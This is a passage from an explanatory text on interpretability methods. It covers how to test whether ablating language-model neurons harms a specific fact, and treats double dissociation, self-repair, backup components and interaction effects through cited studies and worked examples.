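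A sound content effect shows that the direction of the push matters to the answer, but not that the neuron stores the fact. A neuron with a small content effect may still have a role in the fact, since other neurons may make up for its loss. The results for groups of blocks suggest ablating all of a fact's candidate neurons together and comparing the result with a group null. Applying the same shuffle to all of the neurons' output vectors keeps the angles between them, so disturbances that reinforce one another in the real ablation also do so in the null.

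## Testing whether the harm is confined to the fact

An ablation can do far more harm than a size-matched null and still have little to do with one fact. If the direction of a neuron's output matters for the answer "Dublin", it may matter just as much for "Paris", or for every question about Ireland. To find out, a researcher has to test the ablated model on other facts and abilities. The ablation is specific if it harms recall of the target fact and leaves the rest intact.

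### What else to ask the model

The table gives results for four invented neurons, as examples of what to look for. Ablating any one of them lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 20 percentage points. Every row except the last gives the drop in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
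| Capitals of other countries | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Other facts about Ireland | 1 | 2 | 17 | 21 |
| Unrelated facts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Grammar ("is" or "are") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Rise in perplexity on ordinary text | 0% | 1% | 0% | 60% |

Only neuron 1's effect is specific to the fact. Neuron 2 helps with capitals in general. Dai and colleagues' erasure experiments showed this kind of selectivity, for whole relations. Neuron 3 helps with most facts about Ireland, much as the Obama neuron affects many facts about Obama. Ablating neuron 4 does general damage, like a mild version of the collapse that Qin and colleagues caused with three units.

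The questions closest to the target are the most informative, because a researcher who tested only unrelated facts and ordinary text could rule out neuron 4 but not tell the other three apart.

An average fall of 18 points on other capitals could mean that every capital lost 18 points, or that a third of them lost 54 and the rest lost nothing, so it helps to report how many comparison facts fell at least as much as the target. If the score for "Dublin" falls more than the score for each of 99 comparable facts, chance alone would produce that result only 1% of the time, provided that the researcher chose the neuron using different wordings from those in the test.

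### Why the comparison questions must be equally difficult

General damage can look specific if the target question was easier to disrupt than the others. Suppose each question has two plausible answers, and an ablation cuts the right answer's lead in score by 1.5 on every question. If "Dublin" started with a lead of 1, its probability falls from 73% to 38%, and the model switches to "Cork". If "Paris" started with a lead of 5, its probability falls only from 99.3% to 97.1%. The ablation weakened both answers equally, but it seems to have destroyed only one fact. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an answer that starts at 3% can't lose more than 3 percentage points.

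Researchers who study brain damage faced this problem long ago. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) recounts Karl Lashley's 1930 report that rats struggled to run a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore have impaired their running of the complex maze but not the simpler one, even though the missing tissue had no special connection with complex mazes.

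The simplest remedy is to choose comparison questions that the intact model answers with about the same probability as the target. Researchers can also report the change in the right answer's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. The log-odds fall by 1.5 for both "Dublin" and "Paris" in the example. And they can use size-matched nulls to measure how fragile each answer is. A corrected measure of specificity is the content effect on the target fact minus the average content effect on the comparison facts:

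$$S = C_{\text{target}} - \bar{C}_{\text{others}}$$

A fact that any disturbance would upset gets no credit for being upset by this one.

How often each fact appeared in the training data may also matter. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that small neural networks learn frequent items sooner than rare ones, and items that follow a regular pattern sooner than exceptions. The networks also had to be damaged more before they lost the regular items. If language models behave similarly, Oslo is probably a better comparison for Dublin than Paris, which likely appears more often in training data.

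### Single and double dissociation

In neuropsychology, a single dissociation is a case where damage harms one task and spares another. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber considered patients with temporal lobe damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight. He argued that showing they could still do so by touch would not be enough, because visual discrimination might be more vulnerable to that damage. He wanted a second group of patients, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble by touch but not by sight. He called the combination a double dissociation.

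Bullinaria gives a well-known example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular or made-up word he was shown, but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The natural explanation is that people have one system for recognizing whole words and another for applying spelling rules, and that each patient had lost a different one.

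For facts, the same design needs two sets of neurons and two questions:

| | Fall in "Dublin" (points) | Fall in "Paris" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the Dublin neurons | 20 | 2 |
| Ablate the Paris neurons | 1 | 18 |

Both rows together are stronger evidence than the top row alone. Suppose the two ablations differ only in how much damage they do, $s_D$ and $s_P$, and that more damage harms each answer more, though one answer may be more fragile than the other. Ablating the Dublin neurons harms "Dublin" more than ablating the Paris neurons does, so $s_D$ must be greater than $s_P$. But ablating the Paris neurons harms "Paris" more, so $s_P$ must be greater than $s_D$. These can't both be true, so the ablations must differ in kind and not just in severity.

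The argument works only if the researcher compares the two ablations on the same question. Suppose one ablation lowers "Dublin" by 20 points and "Paris" by 10, while another lowers "Dublin" by 30 and "Paris" by 45. Each seems to target a different fact, but the second did more harm to both. The two answers may depend on the same resource, with light damage lowering "Dublin" more and heavy damage lowering "Paris" more. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact, which is easy to produce in a neural network with no separate parts for the two tasks.

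### Double dissociations without dedicated parts

Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't show that either part is dedicated to its task. Plaut's *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) examined a network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network had no separate components for concrete words, such as "chair", and abstract ones, such as "truth". Yet some damage mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, while other damage mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones.

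*Commentary on Thomas* explains that abstract and concrete words both used the network's feed-forward connections and its recurrent connections, which feed activity back. The concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Lesions to the feed-forward connections therefore harmed abstract words more, and lesions to the recurrent connections harmed concrete words more.

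Bullinaria regards his disagreement with Plaut as mostly one of terminology. He argues that damage to a fully distributed network generally produces only single dissociations, once the network is large enough that single units don't act as modules. The two sets of connections in Plaut's network are different parts, even though neither is dedicated to one kind of word. Similarly, "Dublin" and "Paris" could both depend on the same two sets of neurons, but in different proportions. Ablating each set separately would then produce a double dissociation, even though neither set stores either fact.

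Plaut also found that lesions of the same size could have different effects, and that random damage to the same connections could produce either kind of deficit. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, go further, arguing that the apparent double dissociations in their own network were just the two tails of a bell curve. Similarly, among tens of thousands of neurons, a researcher can easily find one whose ablation happens to harm "Dublin" more than "Paris" and another whose ablation does the reverse, so the pair needs testing on new wordings.

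### The Donkey Kong transistor

Around 1960 the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out a problem that better controls do not solve. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The howl is how the remaining parts behave without the resistor. Likewise, if a model answers "Cork" after a neuron is ablated, the neuron's function was not necessarily to suppress "Cork".

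Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this reasoning on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two of the games when removed.

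The processor's transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of the circuits that add numbers, and none of them is specialized for a game. Yet removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong, and removing another stops only Space Invaders. A naive researcher would conclude from this perfect double dissociation that the processor has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalize to other games.

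A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong in a test of three games might stop 40 games in a test of 100. Similarly, a neuron that seems specific to Dublin after a test on three other capitals could turn out to matter for many others, so the comparison set should contain dozens of capitals.

### The case for lesion evidence

Lesions do provide causal evidence, which recordings of activity can't. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls this their main strength, since a deficit after damage to a region suggests that the intact brain needed that region. Its example is H.M., a patient who could form almost no new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. The main weakness of lesions is that a patient may have had other problems before the damage. This barely applies to language models, because a researcher can test the same model with and without the neuron, and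 restore it afterwards.

Davies defends double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence. Its critics have shown that it doesn't logically imply separate modules, but data never logically imply an explanatory theory. The question is whether separate modules explain the pattern better than the alternatives, given everything else we know. The psychologist Nick Chater is more critical of double dissociation as a general principle, but he also thinks each case has to be judged on its merits.

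This seems right, and the microprocessor result is consistent with it. The Donkey Kong transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong and not for the other two games, but it is a mistake to describe its function in terms of the game. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Language models are easier to test, because a researcher can write prompts that differ in one respect, such as the country, and see which differences matter.

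For some purposes, you don't need to know what a part does. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* describes how surgeons briefly disrupt a patch of cortex by stimulating it before they operate. If the patient develops a symptom, the surgeons may leave that patch in place. The patient may still be harmed, though, because the same function may also depend on tissue that the surgeons do remove.

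### Neurons for cultures

Some studies of current models measure the harm to both the target and its neighbors. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used English questions about pictures of food, landmarks and other things from 25 cultures. They used half of the questions to find the 1% of MLP neurons that responded most selectively to each culture, then set those neurons to zero and tested the model on the other half. Since they chose the neurons by activity rather than by their effect on the answers, this test could easily have failed.

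| Model | How they chose the neurons | Change on the same culture (points) | Average change on other cultures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Largest lead over the runner-up culture | −5.5 | −0.6 |
| Pangea-7B | Largest lead over the runner-up culture | −4.3 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Largest lead over the runner-up culture | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Activity concentrated in few cultures | −4.4 | −4.4 |

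In the last row, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on the matching culture and by the same amount, on average, on the other cultures. Comparison questions are essential because the first result alone would look like good evidence of culture neurons.

The first two rows are much better evidence. In Qwen, ablating the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. But the random neurons came from all layers, so ablating them may have disturbed the model less. Most cultures had only 100 to 200 test questions, so a fall of 5.5 points is about 5 to 11 answers, and the averages are more reliable than the result for any one culture.

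### Neurons for kinds of thinking

Han and colleagues asked more broadly whether language models use different neurons for kinds of thinking that the human brain handles in different networks. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on up to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each question came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed to contribute most to the right answer, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

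They then ablated the neurons from one task while the model did a different task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Its neurons ablated, its other tasks (points lost) | Its neurons ablated, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated, its tasks |
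|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is double dissociation on a large scale. Ablating a domain's neurons hurt performance on that domain's tasks more than ablating other domains' neurons did, and more than it hurt performance on other domains' tasks. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the pattern, because average accuracy was similar in all four domains, between 81% and 85%. But the differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate set of social neurons is weak.

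The overall average makes the effect look larger than it is in most domains. Formal reasoning makes up 20 of the 46 tasks, and therefore about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average fall would be 19.1 points. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words.

Similar vocabulary is another possible explanation, since the social tasks all mention people and the physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues have good evidence against it. When they grouped the tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains much better than groups based on prompt similarity did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, grouping by neurons scored 0.78 and the best grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39.

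The choice of replacement activation can also hide a model's dependence on a neuron. Han and colleagues selected neurons whose activations differed between the two versions of the source task. On a task from another domain, the same neurons may have nearly equal activations on both versions, so swapping one activation for the other barely disturbs the model. The small harm outside the domain shows that those neurons don't carry the relevant difference there, but the model may still depend on them.

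Mean and zero ablation can disturb a neuron even when its activation is the same on both versions. Han and colleagues compared all three methods in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the points lost within the domain, then outside it:

| Domain | Value from the other version | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
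| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons remain selective under every method, which is the more important result. But the harm within each domain is two to eight times as large when the replacement comes from the other version of the question. Most of the headline figure therefore seems to come from pushing the model towards a wrong answer rather than from removing the neurons.

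Selectivity also depends on the number of neurons ablated. When Han and colleagues ablated 0.05% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the fall within a domain was 12.9 times the fall outside it, but when they ablated 5%, it was only 2.6 times as large. Such ratios are unstable when the harm outside the domain is close to zero, so the difference in points is a safer summary. For language neurons, the ratio is 44, but another half-point of harm elsewhere would cut it to about 21.

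### Symptoms depend on the damage

Another approach is to compare the kinds of error that different lesions cause. Roll and colleagues took their error categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In five models with about a billion parameters, they zeroed between a quarter and all of one weight matrix in one layer at a time, which damages far more than a single neuron. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms such as unclear meaning and repetition.

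Damage to MLP layers and attention produced at least one symptom about equally often, in 59.4% and 56.8% of responses, but the symptoms differed. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and word forms. The difference remained when the researchers compared lesions with similar total numbers of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain it. But it was small, with an overall distance between the two symptom profiles of 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the researchers set the whole matrix to zero.

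The models' symptoms also differed from people's. The models' responses were less often unclear in meaning (14% versus 45%) and more often stuck in repetition (43% versus 11%). Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesion as a stress test of the model rather than a direct view of what the damaged part normally does, which is close to Gregory's point about the radio.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* reports a closer match with patients. The researchers damaged random units in one layer of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe images, and had it name 158 pictures. Each unit is one coordinate of the residual stream, together with the weights attached to it in that layer. For 97.8% of 278 patients, they found a damaged version of the model that made similar numbers of errors in at least six of seven response categories. They don't claim that the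 mechanisms are the same, and a good match is not strong evidence of a common cause because they had 200,000 versions to choose from for each patient.

The same experiments show that the type of error depends on the amount of damage. As the noise increased, the model tended to move from related words, such as "corn" for peas, to invented ones, such as "sassd" for tractor, and eventually to no answer. The type of error is therefore weak evidence about what the damaged part does, unless the researcher has compared lesions of similar severity.

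The results also depended on which units were damaged, far more with zeroing than with noise. In a smaller comparison with 81 patients, the researchers repeated the experiment with different random choices of units. Between 74 and 81 patients had a close match with noise, compared with 48 to 81 with zeroing. Someone who zeroed only one random set could therefore have reported a close match for 59% of patients or for all of them.

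The cause of that difference is less clear. Noise produced a match for nearly every patient, which left little room for variation. A third method, which was also described as setting the weights to zero, had a narrower range, from 60 to 76 patients. Still, the range under zeroing is a good reason not to rely on one random set of neurons as a control.

### From a whole domain to one fact

Evidence about domains only weakly supports a claim about one fact. It shows that some neurons matter much more to one kind of task than to others. If every neuron contributed equally to everything, the harm from an ablation could not be confined to one fact. But a neuron that helped with every geography question would pass any test that compared geography with grammar.

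Han and colleagues also ablated far larger sets of neurons, more than a thousand at a time, while Dai and colleagues attributed each fact to about four. If 2,000 neurons each contributed slightly to 1,000 facts about geography, ablating all of them would destroy the model's knowledge of geography without affecting its grammar. Yet none would be specific to one fact, and removing any single neuron would do almost nothing.

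In one respect, the results of Han and colleagues suggest that the neurons are not narrowly specialized. The researchers measured the harm to a domain by ablating neurons chosen for one task and testing the model on other tasks. A large fall in performance means that the neurons matter beyond the task used to choose them. If ablating the neurons chosen for Dublin did as much harm to the model's answers about Paris, Oslo and Madrid, that would be evidence against the claim that those neurons store the capital of Ireland.

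The same design would work for facts. A researcher could choose neurons for each of 50 capitals using some wordings of the question, ablate each set in turn, and test all 50 capitals with other wordings. That gives 2,500 measurements, of which 50 pair a set of neurons with its own fact. If the neurons are specific to their facts, those 50 should show much more harm than the rest. The researcher would also need to ask other questions about each country, because neurons that respond to a country in general, such as Ireland, would produce the same pattern.

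## When removing a neuron shows little

The tests so far all start from a neuron whose removal does harm. But a neuron can help supply a fact even if removing it barely changes the model's output. Another part of the model may do the same work or take it over, or the neuron may do only a tiny share of it. Researchers who ablate neurons one at a time and keep only those with large effects will miss these neurons.

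### Two neurons that hide each other

Suppose a model gives "Dublin" a probability of 62%. Neurons A and B both respond when "Ireland" and "capital" appear together, and later layers can produce the answer from either neuron. In a second hypothetical model, neurons C and D each make a small, separate contribution to the answer.

| Neurons removed | "Dublin", neurons A and B | "Dublin", neurons C and D |
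|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| Either one | 61% | 61% |
| Both | 2% | 60% |

Removing one neuron at a time gives the same figures for both pairs, so those figures can't distinguish the pairs. Removing A and B together lowers the probability by 60 points, which is 58 more than the sum of their separate effects. This excess is called the interaction. It also appears in the log-odds, which fall by only 0.04 when either neuron is removed alone but by 4.4 when both are removed, so it isn't an artefact of measuring probabilities.

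Other common measurements have the same problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. An integrated-gradients score computed one neuron at a time would give A just 1 point, the same as zeroing it. Scaling a whole layer together, as Dai and colleagues probably did, would give A and B 30 points each if they shared a layer and played symmetrical roles. But zeroing A alone would then make its score look wrong.

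Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small when it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally do much of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects.

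### Self-repair

Self-repair means that later components make up for an ablated one. Researchers detect it by comparing the ablated component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the component and let every later layer recompute. If later layers also rely on the component, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect.

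McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later MLP layers that had lowered the answer's score now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the redundancy.

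Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta s - \Delta d$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

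Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head helped the model. A small average effect can therefore hide large effects in both directions.

Not all self-repair involves a backup. Ablating a head often shortens the residual stream, and the final normalization then magnifies whatever remains. If $s$ is the right token's original score, and normalization divides the stream by $S$ before the ablation and by $S'$ after it, then

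$$\Delta s = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)s + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

when nothing else changes. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this. Zeroing seems especially prone to it. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens where the head contributed most, and $S/S'$ was above 1 on all of them with zeroing and on 91% with values from random inputs. Rival tokens' scores grow too, so researchers should check the probability as well as the score.

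Rushing and Nanda trace another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Ablating an earlier component leaves these neurons with less to erase. Different neurons do this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair as a whole has a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. They looked beyond the neurons that carried much of each model's true-or-false verdict and examined 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights, chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth. In 52 of these they found what they call a counterweight, which pushes against the verdict neurons' signal even in the intact model. Another 16 passed the signal on, and 13 showed no clear response. For those that did respond, the contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

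$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose given to the verdict neurons, from 1 (intact) to −1 (swapped). The slope $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and it predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. The counterweights therefore responded in proportion to the signal, rather than switching on when it disappeared.

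The meaning of a small effect depends on whether the model has a counterweight or a backup. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to Dublin's lead and a counterweight always subtracts 1 in response. Ablating the neuron lowers the lead by 2, which is its real net contribution. With a backup like neuron B, however, ablation understates how much the model normally relies on the neuron.

The evidence for counterweights is good, but it comes mostly from one true-or-false task and from units selected for their vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. That partly fits the results in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The eight backup heads there added more to the right name's lead as the researchers removed more of the main heads, going from 0.57 in the intact model to 1.68 with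 all three gone. Calling these heads "dormant" seems too strong, since they were already contributing in the intact model.

### Groups of neurons that can each do the job

Knowledge neurons might also back one another up. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, looked for "degenerate knowledge neurons" in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. Biologists call a system degenerate when structurally different parts can do the same job. Here the parts are groups of a fact's knowledge neurons, $B_1, \dots, B_s$. Let $P(B_i)$ be the probability of the right answer when group $B_i$ is active and the others are suppressed. The definition requires, for every group,

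$$P(B_i) \approx P(\text{all groups}), \qquad P(\text{no groups}) \ll P(B_i)$$

The groups are not supposed to be mere spare copies, because each can also help to store other facts.

To find the groups, the researchers first selected knowledge neurons with integrated gradients and clustered those with strong connections. They kept a group only if it was stable and activating it gave the right answer a probability of at least 30%. They then suppressed a fact's groups one after another. In an earlier version, also titled *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), suppressing some of a fact's groups in GPT-2 reduced the answer's probability by an average of 9%, while suppressing all of them reduced it by 56%. When a standard clustering method formed the groups, the reductions were 34% and 39%.

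The pattern looks just like that of neurons A and B, but the test is largely circular. With two groups, suppressing one is the same as leaving only the other active, and the researchers had already filtered for cases where the answer survived that, so a small drop was close to guaranteed. The large drop at the end was less certain, but the researchers had used integrated gradients to select all these neurons for their influence on the answer, so that result is also circular unless they tested the groups on new prompts.

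The sudden drop could also occur because suppressing every group disturbs the model more than suppressing some of them, and harm can rise steeply with the size of the disturbance. The comparison with standard clustering doesn't rule this out, because those groups don't seem to have gone through the same probability filter.

A separate experiment avoids the circularity. When Chen and colleagues trained the models on new facts, about 80% of the degenerate neurons were among those whose weights changed most. The same was true of 61% of knowledge neurons overall in GPT-2, 52% in LLaMA2, and at most 3% of random neurons. The degenerate neurons therefore seem unusually involved in learning, but this is not evidence that each group holds its own version of a fact.

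### One fact spread over many neurons

A fact may not depend on any small group of neurons. Suppose that Dublin's score is 2 higher than Cork's, and that 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.004 to this lead. Removing one neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 88.08% to 88.04%, and removing ten lowers it by less than half a point. Removing all 1,000 reduces it to 12%. The neurons' effects on the score add together, without any backup or self-repair, but each effect is too small to notice.

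If models store facts this way, it might be better to analyze directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across many neurons, than single neurons. Researchers look for directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with knowledge neurons in two Gemma-2 models, using facts from ParaRel. They removed the most active units of each kind and measured the relative drop in the correct answer's probability.

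| Units removed | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 45% | 43% |
| Features of the MLP neurons' activations | 73% | 78% |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% | 55% |
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP layer | 85% | 84% |

Removing one feature from the residual stream after an MLP layer lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron.

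The fairest comparison with neurons uses features of the MLP neurons' activations, because a feature in the residual stream may combine the work of many earlier layers. Even this comparison probably overstates the advantage of features. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, minus that feature, so any reconstruction error can add to the harm. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation would have avoided this. Removing one feature may also shift the residual stream much further than removing one neuron does, so the comparison needs size-matched nulls.

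Features did seem more specific than neurons. The researchers taught the models invented private facts and then tried to erase them by changing MLP weights. When they used features, the two models still answered 60% and 65% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 19% and 20% when they used neurons. That suggests the selected neurons were also involved in many other tasks, although the two methods may have changed different numbers of weights.

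### What one-at-a-time removal can't reveal

A formula shows exactly why single removals miss the connection between neurons A and B. Give both an activation of 1 on the Dublin prompt, and let $a$ and $b$ be the values they take in an experiment. The probability of "Dublin", in percent, could be

$$P = 60 + a + b - 58(1 - a)(1 - b)$$

This gives 62 with both neurons intact, 61 with either one set to zero, and 2 with both set to zero. If a researcher changes only one neuron, to any value, the other stays at 1 and the last term is zero. Every such experiment therefore lies on one of two lines, $a = 1$ or $b = 1$, and would give the same result if 58 were replaced by any other number.

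Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, extend this to components that feed one another. (They copy in activations from other prompts, but the argument applies to other replacement values too.) Suppose A feeds B, and B recomputes its value as $b = ma + c$. Changing A alone moves the model along that line, while changing B alone leaves A at its original value $a_0$. The hidden term is then

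$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The left factor is zero when only B changes, and the right factor is zero when only A changes.

The problem grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues considered every cubic polynomial in $k$ activations, meaning every sum of terms that multiply together at most three activations. Such a polynomial has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, but one-at-a-time interventions supply only $3k + 1$ independent constraints on them. They therefore miss this share of the possibilities:

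$$1 - \frac{3k+1}{\binom{k+3}{3}}$$

For two components, there are 10 coefficients and 7 constraints, so the share is 30.0%. It rises to 62.9% for four components, about the number of knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found per fact, and to 71.4% for five, with 56 coefficients and 16 constraints. These figures are based on the number of possible explanations, not on how likely each one is.

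They also assume straight-line connections between components. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in three models, single interventions always showed some trace of a cubic interaction, but often very little. In 171 of the runs, changing both layers at once made the interaction the researchers predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean-square terms. The exact version of the problem does apply to two neurons in the same layer at the same token position, because neither can affect the other.

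Four measurements are enough to test for an interaction between particular values of two components. If $Y$ is the model's output, the test computes

$$T = Y_{\text{both changed}} - Y_{\text{A changed}} - Y_{\text{B changed}} + Y_{\text{neither changed}}$$

For neurons A and B this is 2 − 61 − 61 + 62 = −58, and for C and D it is 60 − 61 − 61 + 62 = 0. If A feeds B, the researcher has to hold B at its original value while changing only A, because removing A in the ordinary way would let B recompute and so measure something else.

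Kadu and colleagues tested whether a name-copying head's effect on the answer changes when an earlier head in GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit changes. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, averaged over the combinations they tried. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. The changes were also small in a replication on 24 new prompts. So measurements made on one head at a time can still be accurate when another head changes.

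This is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the discovery of backup heads in the same circuit. The researchers set the name-copying head's output themselves, so it could not respond to the earlier head, and that kind of response is why backup heads matter.

### Removing groups and freezing later layers

BERT-base has about 680 million possible pairs of neurons, too many to test on every prompt. But when a fact has only four candidate neurons, a researcher can easily test all 16 combinations, from removing none to removing all four.

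Backups outside the candidate set are harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the known components together, then ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects have grown. This method scored 0.94 at identifying GPT-2 Small's eight backup heads, compared with 0.60 for ablating each head alone and 0.5 for guessing. The score fell to 0.40 when the heads removed first were other sets of three that did similar damage, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. It was much less successful elsewhere. In 12 tests on several mechanisms, the average rank correlation between the growth in a head's ablation effect and the repair it carried out was only 0.12.

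Removing a group of neurons also needs to be compared with removing random groups of the same size, because the damage can grow faster than the number of components removed, as it did in MambaVision.

To find out whether later layers are masking a neuron's effect, a researcher can ablate it twice. The first run, an ordinary ablation, measures the total effect. The second measures the direct effect by freezing the outputs of all later attention heads and MLP layers, and the final normalization scale, at their values from the intact model. If Dublin's score falls by 0.2 in the ordinary run and by 0.5 in the frozen one, later components and rescaling offset 0.3 of the drop. Freezing the later components one at a time during an ordinary ablation can show which ones compensated. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the eight backup heads after removing the main three lowered the correct name's lead by a further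 0.57.

Freezing later neurons does not replace removing neurons as a group. Suppose neurons A and B both feed a later neuron that writes "Dublin", and either is enough to activate it fully. Freezing the later neuron would keep it writing "Dublin" even with both A and B removed, so the answer would seem to depend on neither.

If the effect is still small, the researcher should report how large an effect the test could have detected. For an average over $n$ prompts, the smallest effect that a standard 5% significance test would detect 80% of the time is roughly

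$$2.8 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points, 100 prompts can reliably detect an effect of about 3 points. Nine prompts, about the number of wordings that Dai and colleagues had for each fact, can detect only about 9 points, and the true figure is somewhat worse because the formula is too optimistic for small samples. A null result for a neuron and a single fact is therefore usually weak evidence.

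Sometimes the right conclusion is that the test did not settle the question. Kadu and colleagues tried to compare interactions in the name-copying circuit with those involving control heads, but only 111 of 268 control measurements clearly exceeded the computer's rounding error. They reported the comparison as unresolved instead of treating the remaining measurements as zero.

Even with a precise estimate of a neuron's effect, researchers still need to say what else in the model was working when they removed it. Removing neuron A might lower a model's score by 1 point, give or take 0.1, but removing neuron B as well could lower it by another 59 points.

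## Comparing ablation with patching, tracing and editing

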